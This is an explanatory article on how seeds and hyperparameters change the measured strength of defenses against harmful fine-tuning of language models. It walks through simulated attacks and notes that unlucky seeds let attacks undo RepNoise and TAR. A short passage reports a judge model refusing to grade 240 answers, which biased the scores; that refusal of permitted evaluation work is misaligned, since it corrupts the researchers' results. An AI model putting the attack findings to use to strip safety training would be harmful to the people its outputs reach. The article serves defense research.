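# How Random Seeds and Hyperparameters Affect Which Safety Fine-Tuning Defense Looks Best

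## What fine-tuning defenses do and how they are scored

A safety fine-tuning defense is a training method meant to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after someone trains it further. Developers first teach the model to refuse by training it on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This stage, called safety training or alignment, changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is later training that changes the same weights again. For example, a user might collect hundreds or thousands of labeled news articles and train the model on them to sort articles by topic.

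Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) mixed harmful examples into a harmless training set for Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model. Making just 5% of the data harmful raised the share of harmful answers by more than 15 percentage points. Accuracy on the harmless task hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the damage. Harmless data alone can sometimes weaken safety training too. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, cites several groups that observed this, although *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) found that purely harmless data did not effectively break safety training on any of the three datasets tested.

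As the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rises, the model seems to change in two ways, which researchers track through the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. The loss on the old safety examples goes up, which looks like forgetting. The loss on harmful answers goes down, even for answers that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, which looks more like the model regaining access to abilities it had kept. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) lean towards the second explanation in *Representation Noising*. They cite evidence that safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities and leaves them in the weights, where a little more training can easily bring them back.

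### Who controls the training

Some companies, including OpenAI, sell fine-tuning as a service. The user uploads examples, and the provider trains its own model on them and hosts the result. The user controls only the data, and the provider picks the training algorithm and all its settings. Huang and colleagues distinguish users who upload harmful examples on purpose from users who failed to clean their data, and they consider the second group more common. Researchers usually assume that the provider cannot simply filter out the harmful examples. They describe an attack mainly by the number of examples the user uploads and the share that is harmful.

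When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and retrain it on any data, for any length of time, outside the developer's control. No defense can guarantee that the model will keep refusing under those conditions, so Rosati and colleagues count a defense as viable if attackers would need more training steps than their budget allows. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise assume a limited budget, such as 500 steps, because someone with a large fraction of the original training compute could build an unprotected model anyway. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that only a defense already in the published weights can work. When they let a simulated attacker search over training settings, the existing defenses of this kind largely failed.

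Defenses for fine-tuning services and for open-weight models need different measurements. A service provider fixes its training settings, so one simulated attack with those settings shows roughly what would happen to a customer's model. Attackers with open weights choose their own settings, so a score from one attack describes the defense under only one of many possible sets of choices.

### One evaluation from start to finish

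*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical provider-side evaluation with five steps, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) follows the same outline.

The researchers first train the defense. In the Booster paper, they start from Llama-2-7B and train for twenty epochs, or passes through the data. The data contain 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and, for the defenses that need them, 5,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers. To save memory, they use LoRA, which trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The weights saved at the end are the defended checkpoint. For comparison, they also use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the safe answers to train a checkpoint with no defense, labeled SFT in tables.

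A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of epochs, or the weight of a penalty that the defense adds. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, which during training include the order of the data and the adapter's initial weights. Changing only the seed and keeping every hyperparameter the same produces a different checkpoint from the same method.

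The next step is the attack run, which simulates one harmful fine-tuning of the defended checkpoint. By default, the Booster paper uses 1,000 examples, of which 10% are harmful and the rest come from an ordinary task such as SST2, where the model labels sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. The attack run has its own hyperparameters and seed. Training the Booster defense took 1.86 hours, and the fine-tuning afterwards took 0.10 hours. Repeating the whole method therefore takes about twenty times as long as repeating only the attack on a finished checkpoint.

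The researchers then give the attacked model a fixed set of harmful prompts and collect its answers. The Booster paper uses 1,000 prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with human safety labels. The seed also affects the answers if the program samples each word at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. The prompts have to be new to the model, but Nguyen and colleagues found, as others had before them, that commonly used versions of the data overlapped between safety training, attack and test. They built three separate sets, with 699 questions for the test.

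A judge reads each answer. In this line of work the judge is usually a classifier that the makers of BeaverTails trained to label a question and its answer as safe or unsafe. The harmful score follows directly:

harmful score = 100 × (answers that the judge marks as harmful) ÷ (all answers)

A lower harmful score is better. The classifier takes little compute and is reasonably accurate; Nguyen and colleagues cite 80% to 100% agreement with human labels, depending on the model that wrote the answers. Other judges measure slightly different things. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which grades each answer between 0 and 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is. Rosati and colleagues average the harmfulness classifier's numerical output over all answers instead of counting the answers it labels harmful, so a 0.12 in their tables is not equivalent to a harmful score of 12.

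Last, the researchers measure fine-tuning accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the harmless task that the user fine-tunes it for. Higher is better. For SST2, this is the share of 872 test sentences that the model labels correctly. The harmful score alone would be easy to game because, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe, a defender could get strong resistance just by overwriting the weights with noise, which would make the model useless.

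This whole process produces one row in a table. For the default attack on SST2, Huang and colleagues report a harmful score of 33.7 and a fine-tuning accuracy of 93.1% with no defense, compared with 8.3 and 93.2% with Booster.

### Six defenses and their settings

Researchers sort defenses by when they act. Some change the safety training before any user data arrives, some change the fine-tuning itself, and others repair the model afterwards. A provider changes the safety training once but has to apply the later interventions to every customer's request. Of the six defenses that recur in the comparisons below, five act before fine-tuning and one, Lisa, acts during it.

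Vaccine is designed to reduce forgetting. Huang and colleagues noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers its layers compute from a text. At each training step, Vaccine finds the shift of limited size that most damages the safe answers, applies it, and trains the model to give those answers anyway. It adds one hyperparameter, ρ, which sets the size of the shift. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2, but it also lowered fine-tuning accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%.

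Lisa also works against forgetting, by alternating between K1 steps on safety data and K2 steps on the user's data during fine-tuning. A penalty of strength ρ keeps the weights in each phase close to where the previous phase left them. Huang and colleagues added the penalty because alternation alone was much less effective when few steps used safety data. The hyperparameters are ρ and the split between K1 and K2.

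Booster targets the return of harmful behaviour. It takes one small simulated step of harmful training, checks how much the loss on harmful answers drops, and penalises the drop. In symbols, it minimises

f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α·g)]

where w stands for the weights, f for the loss on safe answers, h for the loss on harmful ones, and g for the direction of harmful training, scaled to length one. The hyperparameters are the penalty weight λ and the step size α, and the result depends heavily on both. With α at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, Huang and colleagues measured harmful scores of 4.7, 8.3 and 72.4. A poor choice of α thus leaves the model far worse off than no defense.

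Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise (Representation Noising) to remove harmful material from open-weight models. Its loss has one term that preserves performance on harmless text, one weighted by α that pushes the internal representation of harmful text towards random noise, and one weighted by β that makes harmful answers less likely.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is also an open-weight defense. Each training step runs several simulated fine-tuning attacks on the current model, measures how well the safeguard survives, and adjusts the model's pre-attack weights to make the attacks less effective. A second loss term preserves general abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues had to choose a coefficient for each term (λ_TR and λ_retain), the number of attacks per step, the number of training steps, and which attacks to simulate. They tested the result against up to 26 attacks, many of which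 were not used in training.

BECON, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, combines a penalty much like Booster's with a second idea from optimisation theory. Gradient-based training tends to be slow where the loss surface curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the condition number, and BECON tries to raise it for harmful data. Their analysis says that a high ratio is not enough if the slope is still steep, so the first penalty flattens the surface around the released weights. This takes seven hyperparameters:

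- ρ, the size of the simulated harmful step
- τ, how strongly training concentrates on the harmful examples most sensitive to that step
- ε, a step size for estimating curvature
- the size of the small batches behind that estimate
- λ1, λ2 and λ3, the weights of the three added loss terms

The notation is easy to confuse across papers because the same letter can stand for different settings. ρ means a shift in embeddings for Vaccine, a penalty strength for Lisa and a step in weight space for BECON, while α has unrelated meanings in Booster and RepNoise. The number of settings matters more than the notation, since rerunning BECON as a baseline requires getting seven new numbers right, compared with one for Vaccine.

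### What a gap can mean

Three of these papers report a harmful score for Vaccine and for a model with no defense under nominally the same attack, which fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest from SST2.

| Source | No defense | Vaccine | Change with Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Vaccine paper | 60.0 | 56.6 | −3.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, Booster paper | 61.7 | 55.2 | −6.5 |
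| Nguyen and colleagues, BECON paper | 36.3 | 44.2 | +7.9 |

Vaccine helps in two of the papers and hurts in the third. The papers used different batch sizes and numbers of test prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues separated their data splits. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the reversal.

Scores also vary within a single paper. Huang and colleagues report a harmful score of 8.3 for Booster under default settings. A later table, which varies the amount of harmful data used in training, gives 4.0 for the default amount, and the paper mentions no change in settings between the two. They also ran Booster with α set to zero, which removes its penalty and should reproduce plain safety training. That run's harmful score is 31.8, while the main table gives 33.7 for no defense.

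The gaps that decide a ranking are often no larger than this. On Llama-2-7B, BECON's harmful score, averaged over three seeds, is 3.2 points below Booster's for SST2 and 2.3 points below for the news-sorting task AGNEWS. On Qwen2-7B, Booster comes out ahead for grade-school arithmetic by 0.3 points, which is about two answers out of 699. Some of these differences may well be real, but each also depends on the seeds, the choice of simulated attack, how much effort went into tuning each method, and which runs were included in the table.

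## Where random variation enters a defense's score

Chance affects a harmful score at five points: defense training, the attack run, the sampling of answers, the choice of test prompts, and judging. It can change the score much more at the early points than at the late ones. If a defense trains badly with one seed, every attack run on that checkpoint starts from a weaker model. In contrast, if the attacked model gives one harmful answer where it would usually refuse, the score changes by only one answer in several hundred.

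### What the seed fixes at each stage

During defense training, the seed determines the data order and the starting values of the LoRA adapter, which is made of pairs of small matrices, with one matrix in each pair starting out random. It also determines any randomness the defense adds, such as BECON's small batches or the data order in each of TAR's simulated attacks. All of these random choices affect the weights of the one defended checkpoint that training produces.

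The attack run's seed sets the order of the attack's training data and, if the attack trains a new adapter, that adapter's initial weights. In some code it also picks which harmful and harmless examples the attack trains on, while in other code those examples are fixed. "Averaged over three seeds" can therefore mean that the defense was trained three times and each copy attacked once, or that a single checkpoint was attacked three times with the same 1,000 examples in a different order.

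Researchers can make an attack run repeat exactly by turning off shuffling, so that training always goes through the examples in file order. Every rerun then gives the same score, but that score is still a single draw from the scores that different orders could give, and there is no reason to think file order is typical. The original RepNoise code worked this way. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that it had no randomness at all, and that the scores spread out once they turned shuffling on. The first release of TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, had a related problem because its test attacks used only data orders from the defense's own training.

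After the attack, the model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Always taking the most likely token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero, and higher temperatures make the choice more random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed with the seed for 13% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model.

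Between 5% and 12% did so even at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. Part of this was inconsistent judging, but the answers themselves also changed. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of the prompts. The answers probably changed because graphics processors handle prompts in batches and can round their sums slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

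Flip rates like these have fairly little effect on an average over many prompts. If the answers to a fifth of 699 test prompts were coin tosses and the rest were certain, most of the tosses would cancel out, and the harmful score would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points. Greedy decoding has a different drawback. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed chatbots usually sample their answers, and that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still answer harmfully a significant fraction of the time when sampled.

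Choosing the test prompts usually involves no seed, unless the researchers draw a random subset from a larger collection. But the prompts are still a sample, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different score. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on half of 150 prompts, the estimated success rate has a standard deviation of about 4 points, even if the model's answers never vary. The same calculation gives 1.7 points for 699 prompts and a harmful score of 30. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, stresses that rerunning a model on the same questions cannot reveal this error, because the questions don't change between runs.

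A judge's labels can vary too. A classifier like the BeaverTails one should give the same text the same label every time, apart from rounding. A chatbot used as a judge samples its verdict, and a seed, where the provider offers one, would make that sampling repeatable. Larsen looked at 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical answers. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the identical answers inconsistently for 9 of those prompts.

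Averaging removes most of a judge's random mistakes but not its systematic ones. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 24% that depended on which model had written the answers. A defense usually changes how a model phrases things, so its score from a particular judge can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to harm. Running more seeds would not correct this.

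### How the variances add up

Papers that rerun a method usually report the mean score. How far would that mean move if the researchers repeated the whole experiment from scratch? Its variance, meaning its average squared distance from the long-run mean, has four parts:

Var(mean score) = σ_D²/n_D + σ_A²/(n_D·n_A) + σ_G²/(n_D·n_A·n_G) + σ_P²/m

The counts and standard deviations are:

- n_D: the number of defended checkpoints, each trained with its own seed
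- n_A: the number of attack runs on each checkpoint
- n_G: the number of times each attacked model answers the full prompt set and the judge labels the answers
- m: the number of test prompts
- σ_D: how much checkpoints of the same defense differ, after averaging over many attacks on each
- σ_A: how much attack runs on the same checkpoint differ, after averaging over many rounds of answers
- σ_G: how much the score differs between rounds of answering and judging with the same attacked model
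- σ_P: how much the test prompts differ in their long-run chance of getting a harmful answer

Each σ is a standard deviation in percentage points. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, which is roughly how far the reported mean typically lies from the true one.

Each divisor counts the independent samples of one source of randomness. Ten attack runs on one checkpoint sample the randomness of the attack ten times but that of defense training only once, so the first term doesn't shrink. The prompt term doesn't depend on the number of runs, so even training a thousand checkpoints wouldn't reduce the error that comes from using a particular set of 699 questions.

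This example uses made-up values, σ_D = 6 and σ_A = 4, and leaves out the last two terms for now. Ten attack runs on one checkpoint give a standard error of √(36/1 + 16/10) = √37.6, or about 6.1 points. Two attack runs on each of five checkpoints give √(36/5 + 16/10) = √8.8, or about 3.0. The second plan is about twice as precise with the same number of attack runs, but it takes more compute because it requires training the defense five times. The table uses Booster's compute times from the previous section.

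| Checkpoints | Attack runs on each | Standard error (points) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 19.6 |

Extra attack runs on a finished checkpoint take little compute, but with these numbers they barely reduce the standard error, because σ_D is larger than σ_A. If σ_D were 1 and σ_A were 6, ten attacks on one checkpoint would give a standard error of 2.1, against 1.9 for two attacks on each of five checkpoints. Using one checkpoint would then be the sensible plan, since it needs less compute and is almost as precise.

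The answer and prompt terms increase the standard error only a little. Suppose σ_G is 1 point, each attacked model answers 699 prompts once, and the harmful score is around 30. For the plan with five checkpoints, the answers add 0.1 to the variance and the prompts add at most 3.0, which raises the standard error from 3.0 to about 3.5. Two defenses tested on the same prompts share part of the prompt error, so some of it cancels in a comparison. The prompt term disappears for a reader who, as Wang puts it, only cares about that specific set of questions, but few people do.

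Attacking a single checkpoint ten times also produces a misleadingly small error bar. The ten scores differ only because of the attacks, so their standard deviation would be about 4 points, and dividing by √10 gives an apparent standard error of 1.3. The correct figure is 6.1, because retraining the same defense could easily move the score by six points.

The formula adds the variances, which assumes that the random effects are independent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out this condition for evaluations of language models in general. Its decomposition also includes interactions, which the simple formula leaves out. For example, one checkpoint might be unusually weak on questions about fraud, and its score would then depend on how many such questions the test contains.

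Every attack run also needs its own seed. If researchers reuse attack seeds 1 and 2 on all five checkpoints, and seed 1 happens to produce a weak attack on each one, the ten runs give only two independent samples of the attack seed's effect.

### What repeated runs have shown

The most systematic measurements of these sources come from ordinary machine learning tasks. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five such tasks: two with images, two with text, and one that predicts whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness, they fixed the hyperparameters and trained 200 times, varying only that source.

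The choice of data caused the most variance. The study varied it by redrawing both the training and the test examples. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training data. On the three classification tasks checked, a simple formula for the error from a limited test set came close to the observed spread, which suggests that most of the variance from data should be counted in the prompt term rather than attributed to training. The study also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times per search method, and random differences between searches contributed about as much variance, on average, as the initial weights.

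Bouthillier and colleagues also explain why repeats stop helping when they share a fixed choice. Let V be the variance of a single run's score, k the number of runs, and ρ the average correlation between runs that share the choice. The variance of the mean is then

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρ·V

As k grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second rises towards ρ·V. Ten attack runs on one checkpoint fit this description because they share the random variation from its training. In the example above, V is 36 + 16 = 52 and ρ is 36/52, about 0.69, so the formula gives the same 37.6.

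In their experiments, averaging more runs soon stopped helping when they varied only the initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, the average was never more precise than that of two fully independent runs. Varying every source of variation except the hyperparameter search took no more compute and gave much better precision, equal to that of 2 to 100 independent runs depending on the task.

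Fine-tuning a language model is closer to an attack run. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 Google model, 2,100 times on four language tasks. They used one seed for the order of the training data and another for the starting weights of the one new layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters. On the three smaller tasks, they ran all 625 combinations of 25 data-order seeds and 25 weight seeds.

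On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over all runs. It averaged 6.6 with the starting weights held fixed and 6.7 with the data order held fixed, so fixing one seed removed almost none of the spread. This suggests that turning off shuffling won't make a score much more reliable, at least where another source of randomness remains. Dodge and colleagues also found that some data orders and some starting weights did consistently better than others on a given task, which is when reusing seeds across checkpoints causes problems. On SST, the movie-review task, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points, but they trained on all 67,000 examples, far more than the 1,000 in a typical simulated attack.

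Much of the spread on the small tasks came from runs that failed outright and did no better than always guessing the most common label. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) found that the training loss barely moved in failed runs. The gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, had shrunk to almost nothing in the lower layers, so most of the model stopped learning early on. Small datasets, which many researchers had blamed, seem to cause failures mainly because they lead to fewer training steps. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three tasks to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed, but the failures almost disappeared when the models were trained for as many steps as on the full data.

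To reduce this variation, they took smaller steps at the start of training and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3. Over 25 seeds on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the standard deviation of the score fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points. Some runs still fitted their training data equally well but scored differently on new examples.

Run-to-run variance depends on the training settings as well as the method, and changing the settings may change σ_A by a factor of ten. Failed runs are also harder to notice in a safety evaluation than in fine-tuning for a useful task, where the result is obviously bad. If a simulated attack fails for a technical reason, the model keeps refusing, and the low harmful score looks like the result of a good defense.

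BERT is small by current standards, and all of its weights change in these experiments. A more recent study has a setup closer to the one in defense papers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they retrained one configuration and changed only the seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the data order. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Because of this variation, they had to drop five conclusions they had already written down.

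Using only 1,000 questions gave an error of ±3.4 points, and the training variance was reportedly roughly twice as large. Bouthillier and colleagues had found the opposite, that the choice of data caused more variation than initial weights or data order. The single bad run seems to account for the difference. Without it, the two remaining scores are 0.2 points apart, and the limited number of questions would be by far the larger source of error.

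Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. According to the paper's calculation, the true value could lie anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. If one run in ten collapses, a set of three runs will include no collapses 73% of the time, and the researchers will conclude that their method is stable.

The size of the spread also depends on what is measured. Under the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words, and the model reasoned in Greek every time. None of these studies measured a harmful score, and Nguyen and colleagues found with RepNoise and BECON that the spread can differ greatly even between defenses facing the same attack.

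### Separating the judge from the attack

An unstable harmful score could come from an unstable attack or an unstable judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separated the two, though for attacks that search for a harmful prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. They ran the same automated search three times with different seeds, each time trying to get an open model with no safeguards to answer the same 100 harmful requests. They then compared which requests had succeeded in each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the same requests succeeded every time and 0 would mean that success in one run did not predict success in another.

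To measure the judge alone, they had it grade one complete set of answers repeatedly and compared the verdicts from two separate groups of gradings. The correlation averaged 0.93, and between 1% and 8% of the labels changed, so most of the instability came from the attack. The request itself mattered more than the attack or the judge. In a statistical model fitted to all the runs, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded.

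The attack probably adds even more random variation in harmful fine-tuning than in a prompt search. A prompt search has a separate chance to succeed on each request, so good and bad luck partly cancel over 100 requests. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights once, and all the answers come from those weights, so an unlucky run can push hundreds of answers in the same direction.

The judge's random errors were small, but its refusals were a worse problem. The judge was a language model with its own safety training, and it refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers. A second judge found that 167 of those were harmful. Counting the ungraded answers as safe would have lowered the measured success of the attack by 7 to 9 points for most of the defenses tested, and running more seeds would not have corrected the error.

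## How much safety scores change when only the seed changes

Changing only the seed can make a working defense fail. Under the same simulated attack, RepNoise got a harmful score of 9.6 with one seed and 46.2 with another, while BECON's scores stayed within 1.5 points of each other. Nguyen and colleagues measured both defenses with only three seeds, but other groups have also seen RepNoise switch between near-complete protection and none.

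### RepNoise with three seeds

The first sign that changing only the seed could change safety scores appeared in the RepNoise paper's appendix. Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for their main results, then tried seeds 7 and 17 under three attacks. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the scores of a model with no defense under the same attacks.

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | No defense |
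|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, lower learning rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 examples, higher learning rate | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 examples, higher learning rate | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

With seed 42, RepNoise withstands all three attacks. With seed 7 it fails against the largest, and with seed 17 it fails against both attacks at the higher learning rate. Someone who saw only the seed 17 results would conclude that the method doesn't work against those two attacks.

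None of the nine RepNoise scores lies between 0.13 and 0.75. The defense either held almost completely or gave no protection, so a mean and standard deviation describe it badly. For the largest attack, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.38, but no run scored near 0.54. The share of seeds on which the defense fails would be more informative. It is two out of three for this attack, but with so few seeds the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

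The differences probably come from training the defense. The original attack code did not shuffle its data, so the attacks were identical for every checkpoint. But each attack was run only once on each checkpoint, and a different data order might have broken a different checkpoint.

Rosati and colleagues say they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of this sensitivity, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They say they picked seed 42 arbitrarily, but they chose the defense's learning rate, number of epochs and penalty weights by searching over many combinations, apparently with that seed throughout. The settings may therefore suit seed 42 unusually well.

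The appendix's text and table also disagree about seed 17. According to the text, it withstood up to three epochs of the attack at the higher learning rate, but the table shows it failing after one. Both report that seed 7 fails against the largest attack.

### Repeating only the attack

Qi and colleagues ran each of the original attacks five times on the RepNoise checkpoint that Rosati and colleagues released, putting the data in a different random order each time. They kept the original code, hyperparameters, test questions and judge. Because they never retrained the defense, all the variation in their scores comes from the attack.

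The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, and turning off shuffling reproduced them. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense. RepNoise can therefore fail after an unlucky defense training run, and a checkpoint that passed its original tests can fail after an unlucky attack run. In the notation of the previous section, σ_D and σ_A both seem large.

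Qi and colleagues did the same with TAR. They tested a checkpoint that Tamirisa and colleagues had trained to lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons, so they measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Higher accuracy after an attack means a weaker defense. Before any attack, the checkpoint scored about 25%, the same as random guessing.

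The TAR paper reports that two of the three attacks failed completely and the other raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results again fell within the range of the five reruns. But the highest accuracy in the reruns was above 60% for all three attacks, close to the original model's accuracy before TAR. So with a different seed, the two attacks that had seemed to fail completely could recover most of the lost accuracy.

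A published score can thus be reproducible and still describe the defense poorly. Tamirisa and colleagues reported results that their attacks can produce, but they gave only one value per attack, so readers could not tell that the same attack could also produce a very different one. This matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

### A ranking that depends on the first seed

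Nguyen and colleagues used one seed to compare BECON with other defenses for open-weight models. RepNoise beat BECON at four of the attack settings. The researchers then ran both defenses with three seeds at the two settings where RepNoise led by the most, an attack with 20 epochs of training and one with a higher learning rate.

| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
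|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Raised learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Raised learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

With the first seed, RepNoise leads by 11.7 points in the 20-epoch attack and by 24.7 points in the attack with the raised learning rate. With either of the other seeds, BECON leads in both attacks by 9 to 20 points. A paper that used only one of these seeds would have shown a large gap, but which defense won would have depended on the seed.

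Averaged over the three seeds, BECON is 6.8 points ahead in the 20-epoch attack. At the raised learning rate, RepNoise has the better mean, lower by 0.75 points, even though it lost with two of the three seeds. Its one very good run outweighs the two bad ones. RepNoise's standard deviation is about 9 times BECON's in the 20-epoch attack and 25 times at the raised learning rate. These ratios are rough because they come from only three seeds, but the two defenses clearly differ in run-to-run variance.

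Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether they changed the seed for the defense training, the attack, or both, so we cannot separate σ_D from σ_A in these numbers. Of the four settings where BECON had lost to RepNoise, they reran only the two with the largest losses. That was a reasonable choice, but they reran none of the settings where BECON had won. Nine of the eleven attack settings in the open-weight comparison still rest on a single seed.

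Some of the remaining single-seed scores probably reflect luck too. As the attacker's learning rate rises, RepNoise's score with the first seed falls from 13.0 to 9.6, then rises to 54.5. A stronger attack should not make the model safer, and the other two seeds scored above 42 at the learning rate where the first scored 9.6. The dip looks like a lucky run, and without the reruns, readers could have mistaken it for a real strength of RepNoise.

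### When the answers are random too

Two other studies changed the seed but also sampled the model's answers at random, so part of the variation they found comes from sampling rather than training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied ordinary fine-tuning with no defense and no harmful examples. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. For each combination of model and dataset, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They gave every checkpoint 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled, both with greedy decoding and at temperature 0.7.

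In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This case seems to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, where sampling adds to the variation. With an average of 0.775, sampling alone would give the score a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, and five such scores would typically span less than 0.05. The observed range is almost twice that, so the training seed probably contributed. But this was the widest of 20 ranges measured at that temperature, so the typical effect must be smaller.

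Variation of this size can hide a small effect but not a large one. Fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness for every combination of model, dataset and seed. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful at temperature 0.7 than with greedy decoding on average over five seeds, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times without retraining it, its scores generally varied more than the original model's, apparently because fine-tuning had left more requests that the model could either refuse or comply with.

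Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested VaccineBooster, a combination of Vaccine and Booster, on ten harmful prompts. They happened to train and attack the default configuration twice, without fixing a seed. After the attack, the refusal rate was 20% in one run and 40% in the other. In the main comparison, it was 30% for Vaccine alone and 50% for Booster alone. VaccineBooster therefore ranks below Vaccine on refusals in one run and above it in the other.

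Sampling could account for the whole difference here. If a model refuses each of ten prompts with a probability of 30%, its refusal rate has a standard deviation of 14.5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of about 20 points, the same as the gap between the two runs. With only ten prompts, the result is therefore almost no evidence of how much the trained models differed. When Akram and colleagues varied the two penalty strengths of their method, the refusal rate moved between 20% and 40%, the same range as for two runs with identical settings.

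The measure of harmful content varied less between runs. An OpenAI moderation tool gave the two VaccineBooster runs average scores of 0.315 and 0.329, where lower is safer, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster. VaccineBooster keeps its lead on this measure with either run. The comparison is still weak because Vaccine and Booster each had only one run, but a score with many possible values can show smaller differences than a count of refusals out of ten.

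### Where the seed matters little

Some defenses vary less across seeds than RepNoise. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a variant of BECON that keeps the terms meant to raise the condition number but drops the penalty that flattens the loss surface. They ran it with three seeds on Qwen2-7B in the fine-tuning-service setting, where most of the user's data is harmless.

| Harmless task | No defense | BECON variant, mean | Standard deviation | Reduction |
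|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (movie reviews) | 33.86 | 7.29 | 1.03 | 26.57 |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 31.00 | 7.10 | 0.93 | 23.90 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 14.54 | 3.62 | 1.47 | 10.92 |

The smallest reduction compared with no defense is 10.92 points, more than seven times the largest standard deviation of 1.47. The researchers didn't report the spread for the undefended model, but it would have to be very large to erase these gaps. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for the finding that this variant protects against this attack.

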